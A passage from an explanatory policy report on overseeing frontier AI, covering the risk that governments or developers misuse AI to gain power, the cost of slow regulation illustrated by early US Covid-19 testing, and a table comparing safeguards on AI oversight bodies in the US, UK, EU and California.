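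Control of frontier AI could also help politicians stay in power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police officers and officials, some of whom refuse to carry out illegal orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a leader whose AI systems could do these jobs would need the cooperation of far fewer people. Nobody has seized power this way, so the argument is speculative. But China already refuses to approve chatbots that give unacceptable political answers, which shows that a government can use model testing to protect itself from criticism.

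Developers could also use powerful models to gain economic or political influence, so leaving AI to companies would not remove the danger. IFP notes that companies have often used imbalances of power to cause harm. The risk from government depends on how much control it takes. An agency that only reads incident reports cannot direct a model, but one that holds the weights can run the model for its own purposes, and a state-owned project would give officials the most control. A government can reduce the risk by testing models on isolated computers and deleting its copies afterwards.

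### The cost of slow or mistaken decisions

An honest regulator can do harm by being slow. The United States confirmed its first case of Covid-19 around 20 January 2020. On 4 February the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a test made by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Many state laboratories soon found that the CDC's kits did not work properly. Other laboratories had developed their own tests, but the emergency rules required FDA authorisation to use them. The FDA did not relax that requirement until 29 February.

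By 28 February the CDC had carried out 459 tests, according to the journal *Science*, while South Korea had tested 65,000 people, about 900 times as many relative to population. The small number of confirmed American cases was falsely reassuring, because the virus was spreading among untested people. The approval rule was only one of the causes of the low level of testing, along with the faulty kits and the CDC's narrow criteria for who could have a test.

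If every developer had to wait for one government laboratory to test its models, a fault in the tests could delay useful models or let dangerous ones through. AISI's hacking tests showed that a low-budget test can make a model look much weaker than it is. An official certificate based on such a test could leave hospitals and banks less careful than if nobody had tested the model. Delay can also harm people when the model could have found software flaws or sped up medical research.

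Rules can also become outdated. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to deal with home taping and which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They also suggest that excessive regulation of nuclear power has caused hundreds of thousands of deaths through air pollution, though they give no calculation for that figure.

Approving products faster can let bad ones through. In March 2020 the FDA let companies sell Covid-19 antibody tests without its review. Many of the tests were unreliable, and in May the agency tightened the rules. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build expertise before they impose strict rules, because officials who wait until a crisis are more likely to regulate clumsily and harshly. The FDA's experience supports their case for preparation, since a regulator that had agreed in advance how to check other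 laboratories' tests could have authorised them sooner without abandoning review.

### Safeguards on the overseer

Lawmakers can limit these dangers with several safeguards, but the existing bodies have only some of them. In the table, "California" means the state's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services, which share oversight duties under SB 53.

| Safeguard | CAISSI | AISI | AI Office | California |
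|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term for the head | No | No | No, though European commissioners serve five years | Four years for the elected attorney general; none for the emergency office |
| Required publication | No | No; publishes by choice | A review of the Office itself by August 2028, but not its test results | Yearly anonymised summaries of incidents, from 2027 |
| Review by legislators | Congress | Parliament | European Parliament | State legislature |
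| Review by judges | Little to review, as it issues no binding orders | Little to review, for the same reason | Court of Justice | A court must approve any penalty |
| Deadline for decisions | Up to 30 days for voluntary tests before release | None | None for finishing an evaluation | Not needed, as it approves no models |
| Narrow mandate | No; also promotes American AI | Yes | No; more than 100 responsibilities | Yes; catastrophic risks |
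| Other overseers of the same models | State governments | None in Britain with powers over developers | None in the EU | New York and Illinois |

Fixed terms protect a director who publishes bad news, but only if politicians respect them. Members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission serve five-year terms, yet Trump dismissed one member, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. A duty to publish is harder to evade quietly, because outsiders notice when a report does not appear. The agency would still have to remove details that could help an attacker, and a judge or a legislative committee could check that it had not also removed details because they were embarrassing.

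Judges can act quickly. Lin temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic on 26 March, 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them. But on 8 April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation, partly because the country was in an active military conflict. The wording of the two laws mattered a great deal, because the one Lin applied covers only adversaries, while the one before the appeals court covers "any person". Congress can therefore protect developers by defining an agency's powers narrowly, without relying on judges to be sceptical.

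Procedural rules are less useful if officials treat them as a formality. The law in Lin's case required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and to explain himself to Congress. He signed the finding and sent the letters, but neither described any alternative the Pentagon had considered.

Deadlines prevent an agency from blocking a model by doing nothing, but legislators have to decide what happens if the agency misses one. Automatic approval favours the developer if the agency is short of staff, and automatic refusal punishes the developer for the agency's delay. Deadlines can also lead to hasty decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before its legal deadlines had more safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data. A reasonable compromise would be to allow the agency a short extension if it publishes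 its reasons.

Having several overseers protects the public if one of them is captured, silenced or wrong. AISI criticised GPT-6 Astra in public while CAISSI was publishing no test reports. But an overseer can provide an independent check only if other governments cannot cut off its access, as the White House's request to developers in September 2026 showed.

More overseers also mean more duplicated work for developers. IFP wants the White House to give each federal agency a clear role, and it warns against "establishing a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused". It still recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre. Dividing the work among agencies would reduce the burden on developers, but if only one agency may examine a given danger, nobody else can correct its mistakes. A federal law that overrode the states' rules would have the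 same drawback.
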